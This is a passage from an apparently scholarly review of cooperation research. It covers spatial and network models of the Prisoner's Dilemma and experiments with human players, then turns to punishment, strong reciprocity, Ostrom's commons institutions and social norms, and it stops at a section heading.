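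The result also depends on who counts as a neighbour. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the scores for players with four neighbours and no self-play. With the same four payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border averages 2.25 a game and the defector facing it averages 2, so cooperators do advance.

Self-play gives cooperators another advantage, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out. Suppose two cooperators are side by side among defectors on a grid where each player has four neighbours, with the simplified payoffs. Each cooperator gets 1 from the other and 1 from itself, for a total of 2, while the defectors next to them get T. Without self-play, each cooperator gets only 1, which is always less than T.

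Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, used the full donation game without self-play. Their players had four neighbours and copied them with a little noise. Cooperators survived only if c/(b − c) was below about 0.021, so the benefit b had to be more than 48 times the cost c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they would have disappeared. Vukov, Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Incipient Cognition Solves the Spatial Reciprocity Conundrum of Cooperation*, say that spatial structure alone opens only "a narrow window of viability", and they let their players tell partners apart.

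### Phase transitions

Szabó and Tőke's 1998 model has two thresholds. At their higher noise level, everyone ends up cooperating if T is below about 1.27 and defecting if T is above about 1.66, while both strategies survive in between. Physicists call a uniform population *absorbing* because copying cannot bring back a lost strategy.

A phase transition is a change from one kind of lasting state to another at a critical value of T. Just below the upper threshold, Szabó and Tőke saw cooperators in small, scattered colonies that drifted, split, merged and sometimes vanished. Cooperation spreads much like an infection, which passes only between neighbours and cannot return once the last case has gone.

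Near the threshold, the exponent of about 0.58 means that halving the distance to the threshold reduces the cooperators' share by about a third. Models of epidemics and rumours on a flat surface have the same exponent, and physicists say that all these models belong to the same *universality class*. The exponent does not depend on most of a model's details, which gives physicists a reason to study simple models.

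A biologist usually wants to know whether cooperators leave more offspring than defectors under particular conditions. That depends on the position of the threshold rather than on the exponent, and the position varies from model to model. In Nowak and May's model, for example, cooperators with eight neighbours can survive until T reaches 2. When Szabó and Tőke added noise to the eight-neighbour game, cooperators died out before T reached 1.4, because noise breaks up the straight borders along which cooperators advance in the original model.

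The kind of network can also change the exponent. Hauert and Szabó compared a square grid with networks in which each player had four partners drawn at random from the population. On the random networks, the share of cooperators fell to zero in a straight line, which means an exponent of 1. Cooperators also survived at higher costs there than on the grid. Hauert and Szabó had expected the opposite, since random links break up local clusters.

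Hauert and Szabó also point out a limit to the comparison with magnets. When an atom in a magnet flips to a lower-energy state, its neighbours share the reduction, so the energy of the whole magnet falls too. But a player who changes to a more profitable strategy may leave the population worse off.

Some physicists use "phase transition" for changes in the game itself. In *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Helbing and Lozano (2009) study how a well-mixed population responds when taxes or other influences alter the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a subsidy could raise S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, from its initial value of 0. Once S exceeds 1, the game becomes a snowdrift game, and the share of cooperators rises gradually with S, reaching 20 per cent at S = 1.5 and a third at S = 2.

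By contrast, a fine on players who exploit cooperators turns the game into a stag hunt if it lowers T from 5 to 2. Universal defection remains stable, but once more than half the population cooperates, everyone ends up cooperating. A government that increased the fine slowly might see no effect for a long time and then a sudden change.

### Players with many neighbours

On a grid everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in many social networks a few people have far more contacts than the rest. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco studied the game on *scale-free* networks, where most players have few links and a few "hubs" have very many. They found much more cooperation there than on regular networks.

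Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, and each neighbour has only two links. With the simplified payoffs, a cooperating hub scores 25, while a neighbour scores at most 2T, which is less than 4. The neighbours copy the hub, and its score rises towards 50. A defecting hub scores more at first, but as its neighbours copy it, it has fewer cooperators to exploit. Its score falls, and it may then copy a cooperating hub.

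The hub's advantage comes from adding up payoffs that are never negative. If players lose 1 point for taking part in each game, every payoff falls by 1 and the order of the payoffs stays the same. The cooperating hub now gets nothing from its 25 cooperating neighbours and loses 1 point in each game with the others, for a score of −25. A neighbour with two links cannot score less than −2, so nobody copies the hub. As Roca and colleagues note, the two sets of payoffs are not equivalent when players have different numbers of neighbours, although an economist would treat them as the same game.

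They also found that hubs reliably increase cooperation only in the snowdrift game, where a cooperator gains something even from a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect depends heavily on the update rule. Kleineberg's *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) reports that uneven numbers of links can even hinder cooperation. In his model, clusters of cooperators close to each other sometimes sustained cooperation better than hubs did.

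### The rule b/c > k

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that in the donation game on a large network where everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperators if b/c > k. This means that cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if rare mutations keep reintroducing both types. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperators on a ring, where k is 2, but not on a square lattice, where k is 4.

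The condition assumes *death–birth* updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to their fitness. It also assumes weak selection, meaning the game affects fitness only slightly.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for a site that borders both, the cooperator has given up c for each of its k neighbours, or kc in total. Each competitor has k − 1 neighbours besides the contested site. Because neighbours often descend from the same recent ancestor, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector does, and so receives b more. The average difference between the cooperator's payoff and the defector's is therefore b − kc. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1 on the ring (k = 2) and −1 on the square lattice (k = 4).

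Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, give a more general condition for any payoffs:

σR + S > T + σP, where σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1)

In a well-mixed population, σ is 1. On a network it is larger, which gives more weight to the payoffs for meeting one's own type. For the donation game, the condition reduces to b/c > k. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, σ must exceed 2.5. A ring meets this requirement, with σ = 3, but a square lattice does not, with σ = 1.67.

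Other update rules give different results, even when the network and the payoffs stay the same:

| Update rule | Condition for cooperation | Ring, b = 3 and c = 1 | Square lattice, b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player dies and its neighbours compete for the site | b/c > k | Succeeds | Fails |
| A player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness | b/c > k + 2 | Fails | Fails |
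| A player compares itself with one random neighbour | None | Fails | Fails |

Cooperation always fails under the third rule because a cooperator competes directly with a neighbour it has just helped. The cooperator receives b more than the defector from its other neighbours, but it has also given b to the defector. These amounts cancel, leaving the cooperator behind by kc. Hauert and Szabó's players also compared themselves with one neighbour, and cooperators could survive in that model only because payoffs strongly influenced copying.

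Mathematicians have since extended the results for death–birth updating. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, proved that cooperators can win a Prisoner's Dilemma on a one-dimensional lattice even when selection is not weak, with the chance of copying a neighbour proportional to that neighbour's payoff. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied networks whose links differ in strength. On these networks, an "effective degree" replaces the number of neighbours, so a person with one close friend and many distant acquaintances may count as having few neighbours.

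### When space hinders cooperation

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. This was surprising because the snowdrift game seems more favourable to cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma. With snowdrift payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, for example, half of a well-mixed population cooperates. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) explains that compact clusters do not protect cooperators in the snowdrift game the way they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

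In the snowdrift game, each strategy earns more than the other when few neighbours use it. With these payoffs, a player with six cooperators among eight neighbours earns 9 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. With only two cooperators, the player earns 3 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. A dense patch of cooperators therefore tends to turn to defection, whereas in a stag hunt it tends to grow.

Roca and colleagues later found that much of the apparent difference between the snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma came from different update rules. Nowak and May's players always copied the best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli's compared themselves with one random neighbour and copied it with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule for both games, the lattice had similar effects on both. The lattice increased cooperation until T reached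 about 1.7 when players copied the best neighbour, but only until about 1.15 under proportional copying. Above these values, it reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game.

*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) reports that a lattice has a significant effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if players always copy their most successful neighbour. A lattice has no effect on players who choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, since that reply is always to defect. The models therefore predict more cooperation among people on a lattice only if people always copy their most successful neighbour.

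### Four experiments with people

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tested how people change their strategies. They placed 400 players on 25 lattices of 16 people each. Everyone had four neighbours and made the same move towards all of them. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed after every round. Cooperation declined in both kinds of group.

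Players sometimes copied more successful neighbours, but they also often changed strategy in ways that imitation could not explain. Biologists would treat these changes as mutations, and they were more frequent than most models assume. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that people updated their strategies in the same way whether or not their neighbours stayed the same.

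Sixteen players may be too few for clusters to form. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) therefore had 169 people play together on a 13 by 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. Cooperation fell to about 20 per cent, which is typical of public goods experiments without spatial structure.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger test. Of the 1,229 players, 625 were on a lattice where each had four neighbours, and 604 were on a network with hubs. Cooperation settled at about a third on both, so the hubs that had helped cooperation so much in Santos and Pacheco's simulations made no difference here.

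Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) obtained a different result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. More than a thousand people recruited online played a donation game in which the researchers varied the benefit and the number of neighbours. Cooperation stayed high in fixed networks where b/c was greater than k. It declined where b/c was less than or equal to k, and where the researchers reshuffled the players.

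| Experiment | Players | Neighbours | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400 | 4 | Declined with fixed and with changing neighbours |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 169 | 8 | Fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1,229 | 4, or varying numbers | About a third on both networks |
| Rand and colleagues | Over 1,000 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stayed high only where b/c > k and neighbours were fixed |

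### Why the results differ

Rand and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had found no benefit from fixed networks because cooperation was not valuable enough for the number of neighbours. The general condition with σ can be used to check this explanation against the two Spanish experiments, which both used T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. Grujić and colleagues gave each player eight neighbours, so σR is 9, less than T, and the theory correctly predicts that their lattice would not favour cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice had four neighbours per player, so σR is 11.7 and the lattice should have favoured cooperation. The value of cooperation therefore cannot explain all the differences between the experiments.

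Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that players responded to what their neighbours had done and ignored how much their neighbours had earned. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. People who had just defected were much less responsive and usually kept defecting. Grujić and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2010 and called it "moody" conditional cooperation. They also found that some people nearly always defected and a smaller number nearly always cooperated.

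Such behaviour removes the process that protects clusters of cooperators in Nowak and May's model, where defectors at the edge of a cluster start cooperating because the cooperators next to them earn more. People who ignore their neighbours' earnings have no such reason to switch, and cooperators at the edge become less likely to cooperate because they see some of their neighbours defecting.

The success of b/c > k in Rand and colleagues' experiment is therefore not good evidence that people imitate successful neighbours. Conditional cooperation can produce roughly the same condition. Suppose that each person's chance of cooperating equals the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. A player who defects once saves kc. The chance that each of the k neighbours cooperates then falls by 1/k, so the player can expect to lose one act of help, worth b, in the next round.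 Counting only that round's loss, the player is worse off for defecting if b is greater than kc.

This calculation treats the network as a repeated game, which is accurate for anyone who keeps the same neighbours. It also helps to explain why cooperation is difficult with many neighbours. Players in these experiments could not cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another, so a player who stopped helping a defector also stopped helping all their other neighbours. Each person's behaviour has a large influence on how the others respond when players have two neighbours, but little influence when they have eight.

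### Letting people choose their partners

People outside the laboratory can often avoid those who treat them badly. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) models players who can change their links as well as their strategies. If players replace links quickly enough, defectors lose their partners before gaining much from exploiting them.

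Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested whether people cooperate more when they can change their network links, using 785 participants, in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed, when the researchers reshuffled it every round, and when players could change their links only rarely. It stayed high when players could often make or break links. Players tended to leave defectors and form links with cooperators, so cooperating brought a player more partners.

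People need to know how potential partners have behaved to choose between them. In *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) varied how much of each player's record the others could see. Cooperators formed longer-lasting links with each other when players could see a longer record. The researchers concluded that reputation sustained cooperation more than the ability to change links did.

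These experiments, like Nowak and May's model, produce clusters of cooperators. In the model the clusters form because strategies spread locally, but in the experiments they form because people deliberately seek out cooperators. Biologists would recognise this as a market for partners, and economists would point out that a player who expects to lose partners by defecting has a selfish reason to cooperate.

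### What physicists now conclude

Because the details matter so much, Roca and colleagues warned in 2009 against generalising from any one of these models. In *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), 22 researchers make a similar criticism of physicists' research on society more widely. They list "over-universal claims" among their field's weaknesses, along with weak evidence about causes and too little attention to institutions and to what people's actions mean to them. They want physicists to look for regularities that hold under stated conditions, and to keep testing their models against data.

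They discuss a related problem in models of financial markets, where many different assumptions can reproduce the same overall pattern. A model that fits the pattern may therefore have the wrong mechanism. The network experiments have the same difficulty, since both imitation and conditional cooperation can lead to a threshold near b/c = k. An experimenter could tell the two apart by hiding the neighbours' earnings but not their moves, which should change the behaviour only of people who imitate success.

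Other physicists continue to study the original lattice for its mathematics. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) examines when a small change to Nowak and May's grid spreads until it alters the whole pattern, and traces the start of this chaos to the instability of small local arrangements of players. It also finds conditions under which very small disturbances die out but larger ones sustain the chaos. These results concern players who always copy the best neighbour, so the experiments with people do not contradict them.

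## Punishment and norms: motives, institutions and evolutionary causes

In most network experiments, players who stop helping a defector also stop helping the neighbours who cooperate. Any group that shares the results of its work has the same problem. A union member can't deny a pay rise to colleagues who refused to strike, and if she stays out of the next strike, she also lets down everyone who joined the last one. She can, however, punish the strike-breakers directly by refusing to speak to them. Direct punishment spares the cooperators, but it takes effort and may provoke revenge, so researchers have to explain why anybody does it.

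### Collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption, then held by many social scientists, that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. He defined a collective good as one that a group cannot provide to one member and withhold from others. A worker gets the pay rise that her union wins whether or not she pays her dues, so she may prefer to let others pay.

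Olson expected this problem to be worst in large groups. Suppose each dollar of dues raises a group's total pay by $3, divided equally among its members. In a group of two, a worker who pays a dollar gets $1.50 back, so she gains by paying even if the other worker does not. In a group of 100, she gets back 3 cents. Olson argued that large groups therefore need either compulsion or *selective incentives*, benefits that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance for union members.

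Hardin's *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma* (1971) recast Olson's problem of collective action as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* analyses collective action in the same way.

Some collective goods create games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a street lamp costs 100 dollars and is worth 150 dollars to each of several households, any of them would rather buy it alone than go without, but each would prefer that a neighbour bought it, so they are in a snowdrift game. If a strike succeeds only when every worker joins, the workers may be in a stag hunt.

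In 1998 the sociologist Peter Kollock surveyed proposed solutions to social dilemmas. He called a solution *motivational* if it relies on people's concern for others, *strategic* if it shows how selfish people can influence each other within the existing game, and *structural* if it changes the rules. Tit for tat is a strategic solution, and dividing a common pasture into private fields is a structural one. Punishment is harder to place because introducing fines changes the rules, but the fines deter nobody unless some people are willing to impose them.

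### Who will punish?

In *Reciprocity* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala shows how punishment can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 into a stag hunt. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. If the cooperator can then give up 1 to take 3 away from the defector, they end up with −1 and 0. A player who expects this does better by cooperating with a cooperator, which brings 2, than by defecting, which now brings 0.

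The threat works only if the player believes it. Punishing lowers the cooperator's payoff from 0 to −1 and, in a one-shot game, brings nothing in return. A selfish cooperator would therefore not punish, and a defector who knew this would not be deterred.

In a larger group, everyone gains when a defector reforms, but only the punisher makes a sacrifice to bring that about. Punishing is therefore a contribution to a collective good, and each member would rather leave it to somebody else. Social scientists call this the *second-order* problem. Punishing people who fail to punish does not obviously solve it, because that also requires somebody to make a sacrifice. The psychologist Pat Barclay, replying to Guala in the same journal, notes that an experiment he ran with Toko Kiyonari found no punishment of non-punishers.

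The second-order problem may still be easier to solve than the original one. Contributing lowers a player's payoff in every round, but punishing lowers it only when somebody defects. If the threat of punishment deters most defection, people who are willing to punish do nearly as well as people who only contribute.

### Paying to punish strangers

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which 240 students in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money per round, and every unit that a player contributed brought 0.4 units to each of the four members. Each player ended the round with 32 units if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed.

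The students played six rounds with punishment and six without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others in their group had contributed and could pay to reduce another member's earnings, by 3 units for each unit spent. Fehr and Gächter formed new groups after every round, and no two players met more than once under the same rules, so a punisher could not benefit if the target contributed more afterwards.

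The next table shows the second-order problem in this game. It assumes that three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing.

| | Free rider's earnings | Earnings of a contributor who punishes | Earnings of a contributor who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 44 | – | 24 |
| Two contributors spend 3 units each | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| All three spend 3 units each | 17 | 21 | – |

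The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so two punishers are enough to make free riding unprofitable. The third contributor saves 3 units by leaving the punishment to the other two.

Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, as Vromen (2017) reports in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. About three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without it. Most of the punishment came from people who had contributed more than average and fell on people who had contributed less. When Fehr and Gächter asked the students how they would feel about a free rider, most said they would be angry.

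High contributions did not always make the groups richer, because each unit a player spent on punishment cost the punished player three more. Guala reports that punishment often lowers total earnings in such experiments, and that it does little to increase cooperation if the punished player loses less than three units for each unit spent. When Gächter and colleagues kept the same groups together for 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, largely because they seldom needed to punish. But people who expect to meet 50 times also have selfish reasons to cooperate, so this result does not show that the gains from punishment cover its cost among strangers.

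### Motives and evolutionary causes

Fehr, Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and others took such experiments as evidence of strong reciprocity, the willingness to reward cooperators and punish defectors at one's own expense. To them, kin selection and reciprocity seemed unable to explain the students' behaviour, because the students were unrelated, would not meet again and could not build a reputation. *The nature of human altruism* (2003), by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, concludes that gene-based theories cannot explain important patterns of human altruism and that researchers also need theories of cultural evolution.

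In *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (2011), the biologists Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner objected that treating strong reciprocity as an evolutionary explanation of cooperation confuses two kinds of cause. The biologist Ernst Mayr had distinguished them in 1961, using the example of migrating birds. The proximate cause of a bird's departure is a trigger such as falling temperatures or shorter days. The ultimate cause is that birds which migrated left more offspring than birds which stayed. Strong reciprocity is a disposition that makes people cooperate and punish, so it is a proximate cause. Biologists still have to explain why people evolved to have it.

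As Vromen explains, one of the biologists' main examples was a brain-imaging study in which Dominique de Quervain, Fehr and others examined why people punish when they gain nothing material. They concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing. The biologists read this as an attempt to use a feeling to explain how punishment evolved. Vromen replies that "why" can also be a question about motives, and that the study refers readers to other work for evolutionary models.

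Bowles and Gintis accept the distinction, writing in a passage Vromen quotes that ultimate explanations "remain silent as to the proximate motives" behind helping. They offer separate models of how strong reciprocity could have evolved. In some, groups with more punishers cooperate better and outlast other groups. The punishers' disadvantage within their own group is small because they rarely have to punish once defectors are scarce. Other models start from culture, with groups that have norms and exclude people who break them from shared food or marriage. Natural selection then favours people who readily adopt norms.

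Vromen concludes that the biologists misjudged the project, though he concedes that its advocates were sometimes careless. The advocates often treated Trivers's reciprocal altruism as a theory of selfish motives, although Trivers himself had suggested that reciprocity works through feelings such as gratitude and moral anger. The biologists are right on this point, because evidence that punishers do not calculate their future gains rules out a selfish motive, but anger could still have evolved because it usually brought such gains.

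Suppose Anna has contributed all 20 of her units and sees that a stranger has contributed nothing. She is furious and pays 3 units to take 9 from him. Barclay, who makes a similar point about anger, would say that her temper may have evolved because people who got angry when cheated were treated better afterwards. Bowles and Gintis could say that it evolved because groups containing people like Anna survived, even though such people did slightly worse than their calmer neighbours. Both explanations allow that Anna expects nothing in return for the 3 units she paid. They differ over whether people like her left more surviving children than their neighbours did in the communities where this temper evolved, which her behaviour in the laboratory cannot settle.

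Some critics argue that people punish strangers by mistake, because humans evolved in small communities where they would usually meet again. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reject this explanation on the basis of experiments and anthropologists' reports. Guala also thinks the critics should drop it, since participants behave differently in one-shot and repeated games and punishment does not fade even after 50 rounds. Barclay replies that unprofitable behaviour can persist for as long as the situation keeps provoking the same emotion, and people may be angry at a stranger even when they know they will never meet again.

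Nicolas Baumard, another commentator, proposes testing the evolutionary theories against how people punish. If punishment evolved to protect the group, he argues, people should punish more severely when an offence is hard to detect or when many others will hear of the penalty, because this deters more offenders. If it evolved from individuals' interest in fair exchange, the penalty should match the harm. Experiments mostly find that people respond to the harm and the offender's intentions and ignore the chance of detection. This is good evidence about what punishers want but weaker evidence about evolution, because a simple urge to repay harm with harm could also deter offenders well enough to help a group survive.

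### Other cities and other incentives

In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported a similar public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston.

People punished free riders in all the cities, but the cities differed much more in *antisocial punishment*, in which players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and common in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, and where it was common, punishment did little to raise contributions. Some of it was probably revenge by free riders against those they suspected of punishing them. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment where the rule of law was weak and surveys showed more tolerance of tax evasion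 and fare dodging. With only 16 groups of students, they could not establish that these differences caused the behaviour. The experiment shows, however, that a chance to punish is not enough to produce cooperation.

Incentives also affect how people punish. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, had 80 people play five rounds without punishment and five with it. Players could see how much money each of the others had accumulated, and their final payment depended on their rank in the group. Contributions did not recover when punishment became possible. How much players had contributed did not predict how much they were punished. In the last two rounds, players with less money than the rest of their group punished more.

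Players who were paid by rank had little reason to cooperate. A contribution helps all members of the group equally but costs only the contributor, who therefore falls in the ranking. Paying by rank thus removed the common gain that makes a public goods game a social dilemma. The result is still relevant to workplaces that reward people for outperforming their colleagues.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

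Guala distinguishes two readings of the punishment experiments. The narrow reading is that they measure people's attitudes to norm-breakers, and the wide reading is that they reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in everyday life. He accepts the narrow reading, which hardly anybody disputes, but not the wide one, because he finds almost no evidence that people outside the laboratory give up much to punish free riders.

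His main evidence comes from small societies without a central authority. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa. Most were criticism, mockery or gossip. Eight per cent harmed the punishers in some way, such as by breaking a friendship, but none of those cases concerned free riding or a failure to share. Only 2 per cent led to a physical confrontation, and nobody was seriously hurt. When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked the Hadza of Tanzania how they dealt with lazy or stingy people, they most often said they moved away from them.

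Guala retells a case that Colin Turnbull observed among Mbuti hunters in central Africa. The hunters set their nets in a long arc, and the women drove animals towards them. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. On the way home the other hunters mocked him, and at a meeting a respected elder suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important for the group. The few families with Cephu could not hunt efficiently alone, so he apologised. The group then searched his family's huts and took all their meat, even from the cooking pot. Later that evening a member of the group brought him some food.

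Cephu lost a great deal, but the others lost very little by punishing him. They acted together, so he could not retaliate, and they ate the meat instead of destroying it. Guala distinguishes two kinds of cost. Punishment has an *absolute* cost if the punisher loses more than they gain from the cooperation it protects, and a *relative* cost if people who did not punish end up better off than those who did. Suppose nine of ten hunters each spend 1 unit of effort punishing a cheat, and all ten gain 2 units from better hunting. The nine are each better off by 1, so there is no absolute cost, but the tenth is better off by 2, so there is a relative cost. If all ten take part, there is no relative cost either.

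Violent punishment is more dangerous. In some of these societies jealous husbands kill rivals, but such killings tend to start feuds and split groups. Most experiments don't let players retaliate against punishment. In the few that do, people avenge about a quarter of punishments, and cooperation declines much as it does in games without punishment.

Other researchers think Guala counts too few of the costs of punishment. Gabrielle Adams and Elizabeth Mullen point out that employees may lose trust in managers who punish their colleagues, that people think less of those who spread negative gossip, and that whistle-blowers often lose their jobs. They also describe a law school that gave up about $500,000 a year in federal funds because it barred military recruiters over the army's treatment of gay soldiers. A 2010 study by Devesh Rustagi and colleagues of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia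 also poses a difficulty for his view: groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol.

Punishment would also be rare if the threat of it worked, so a shortage of recorded cases does not prove that people are unwilling to make sacrifices to punish others. Guala's better evidence is that most of the punishments anthropologists observed required little sacrifice from the punisher. He acknowledges that the records are too imprecise to rule out costly punishment altogether.

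### Rules that people make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals for generations. In the standard dilemma, the players choose independently, cannot change the rules and have nobody to enforce an agreement. Ostrom found that real users of a resource often talk to each other, watch each other and write new rules.

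In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because neighbours could see how many animals each family kept. The official who fined offenders kept part of the fines.

Villages in Trentino, in northern Italy, adopted similar charters between about 1200 and 1800. Guala summarises a study by the economist Marco Casari of more than 200 villages. The charters banned villagers from selling grazing rights to outsiders and required a large majority to admit a new member, so families expected to deal with each other for generations. Guards kept a third of every fine they imposed. Villagers had to attend regular meetings, and a local court settled disputes.

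Such rules can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. Suppose two herders can each respect or exceed their quota, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A guard catches half of all offences and imposes a fine of 6, so an offender loses 3 on average.

| | Other herder respects the quota | Other herder exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the quota | 3 | 0 |
| Exceed the quota | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

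Each herder now does better by respecting the quota, whatever the other does. The guard receives 2 for each offender he catches, so he has a selfish reason to punish. This solves the second-order problem for everyday enforcement, although somebody still had to organise the charter. Guala observes that Ostrom was mainly concerned with this cost of creating an institution, while theorists of strong reciprocity are concerned with the continuing cost of punishing. He allows that strong reciprocity may help motivate people to create institutions.

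Ostrom tested some of these ideas in experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner, published in 1992. Players shared a resource they could easily overuse. Groups whose members could fine each other but not talk used the resource with more restraint, but the fines cost them so much that they ended up worse off than groups that could do neither. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90 per cent of the possible maximum, even after paying for enforcement.

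The effect of talking is hard to explain with the standard theory, which predicts that selfish players will not keep promises that nobody can enforce. Talking can help a group agree on a plan, and lets people find out who is likely to cooperate. People may also feel bound by what they have said.

### Norms and payoffs

Sociologists would say that the players had created a norm, a shared rule about how people should behave, which group members support by approving and disapproving of each other's conduct. A norm is more than a regular pattern of behaviour. Sleeping at night, for example, is common but not a norm, because nobody disapproves of a nurse who works then.

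Some sociologists explain norms by the interests of the people who benefit from them. James Coleman argued in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) that people demand a norm when other people's actions affect them, as smoking affects others in a room. A norm exists once the group accepts that the people affected have a right to control the action. Whether the norm lasts then depends on whether they can share the burden of enforcing it, which is the second-order problem again.

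Others reply that people also follow norms because they believe in them. The 2025 paper *Cooperative behavior and affect heuristic* restates this view, noting that self-interest is one common motive but that people also act on values and moral principles. The sociologist Raymond Boudon called such action "axiologically rational", meaning that a person has good reasons for it that do not depend on its consequences. For example, a juror may refuse a bribe without weighing the money against the risk of prison.

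A field experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 illustrates why it can be a mistake to treat a norm as one more cost. When some Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, although a standard model predicts that a fine will reduce lateness. The number stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and that the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

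An economist can model this by including guilt in the parents' payoffs and removing it once the fine is introduced. But as with Sen's prisoners, the economist would first have to know what the parents thought they owed the teachers and how a fine would change that.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a compromise in which people follow a social norm if they expect most others to follow it and believe that most others think they should. A game whose money payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma can then become a stag hunt in the players' preferences, as it can for people who dislike inequality. Unlike a general dislike of inequality, these preferences depend on beliefs about what other people approve of. Researchers can test this by changing what participants are told about other people's opinions while keeping the money and the expected behaviour the same. If cooperation changes, the participants'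 views of what is right matter in addition to their earnings and their predictions of what others will do.

Norms also determine which punishments people accept. When the Mbuti emptied Cephu's cooking pot, the whole camp regarded it as justice. If one hunter had done the same on his own, Cephu would have lost just as much meat, but the others might have called it theft.

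## Whether the game explains real cooperation

A researcher can describe Mbuti hunters or Alpine herders as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the description may not explain why they cooperated. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, the philosophers of science Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue that the game has largely failed to explain anything that interests social scientists or biologists. They report that almost 16,000 articles about it have appeared in the journal archive JSTOR since 1960, and they think the results have not justified the effort.

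Their argument has four premises:

1. Social scientists use the game mainly to explain why people outside the laboratory cooperate or fail to.
2. Such an explanation has to identify causes, which are features of a situation that make a difference to what people do.
3. The most famous detailed attempt, on informal truces in the First World War, gets some causes wrong and omits others, and a historical study had already explained the truces better.
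4. Other detailed attempts are rare, because most research on the game consists of theory and laboratory experiments.

They conclude that researchers should study real cases closely and find out from them which theory is useful.

### What would count as an explanation

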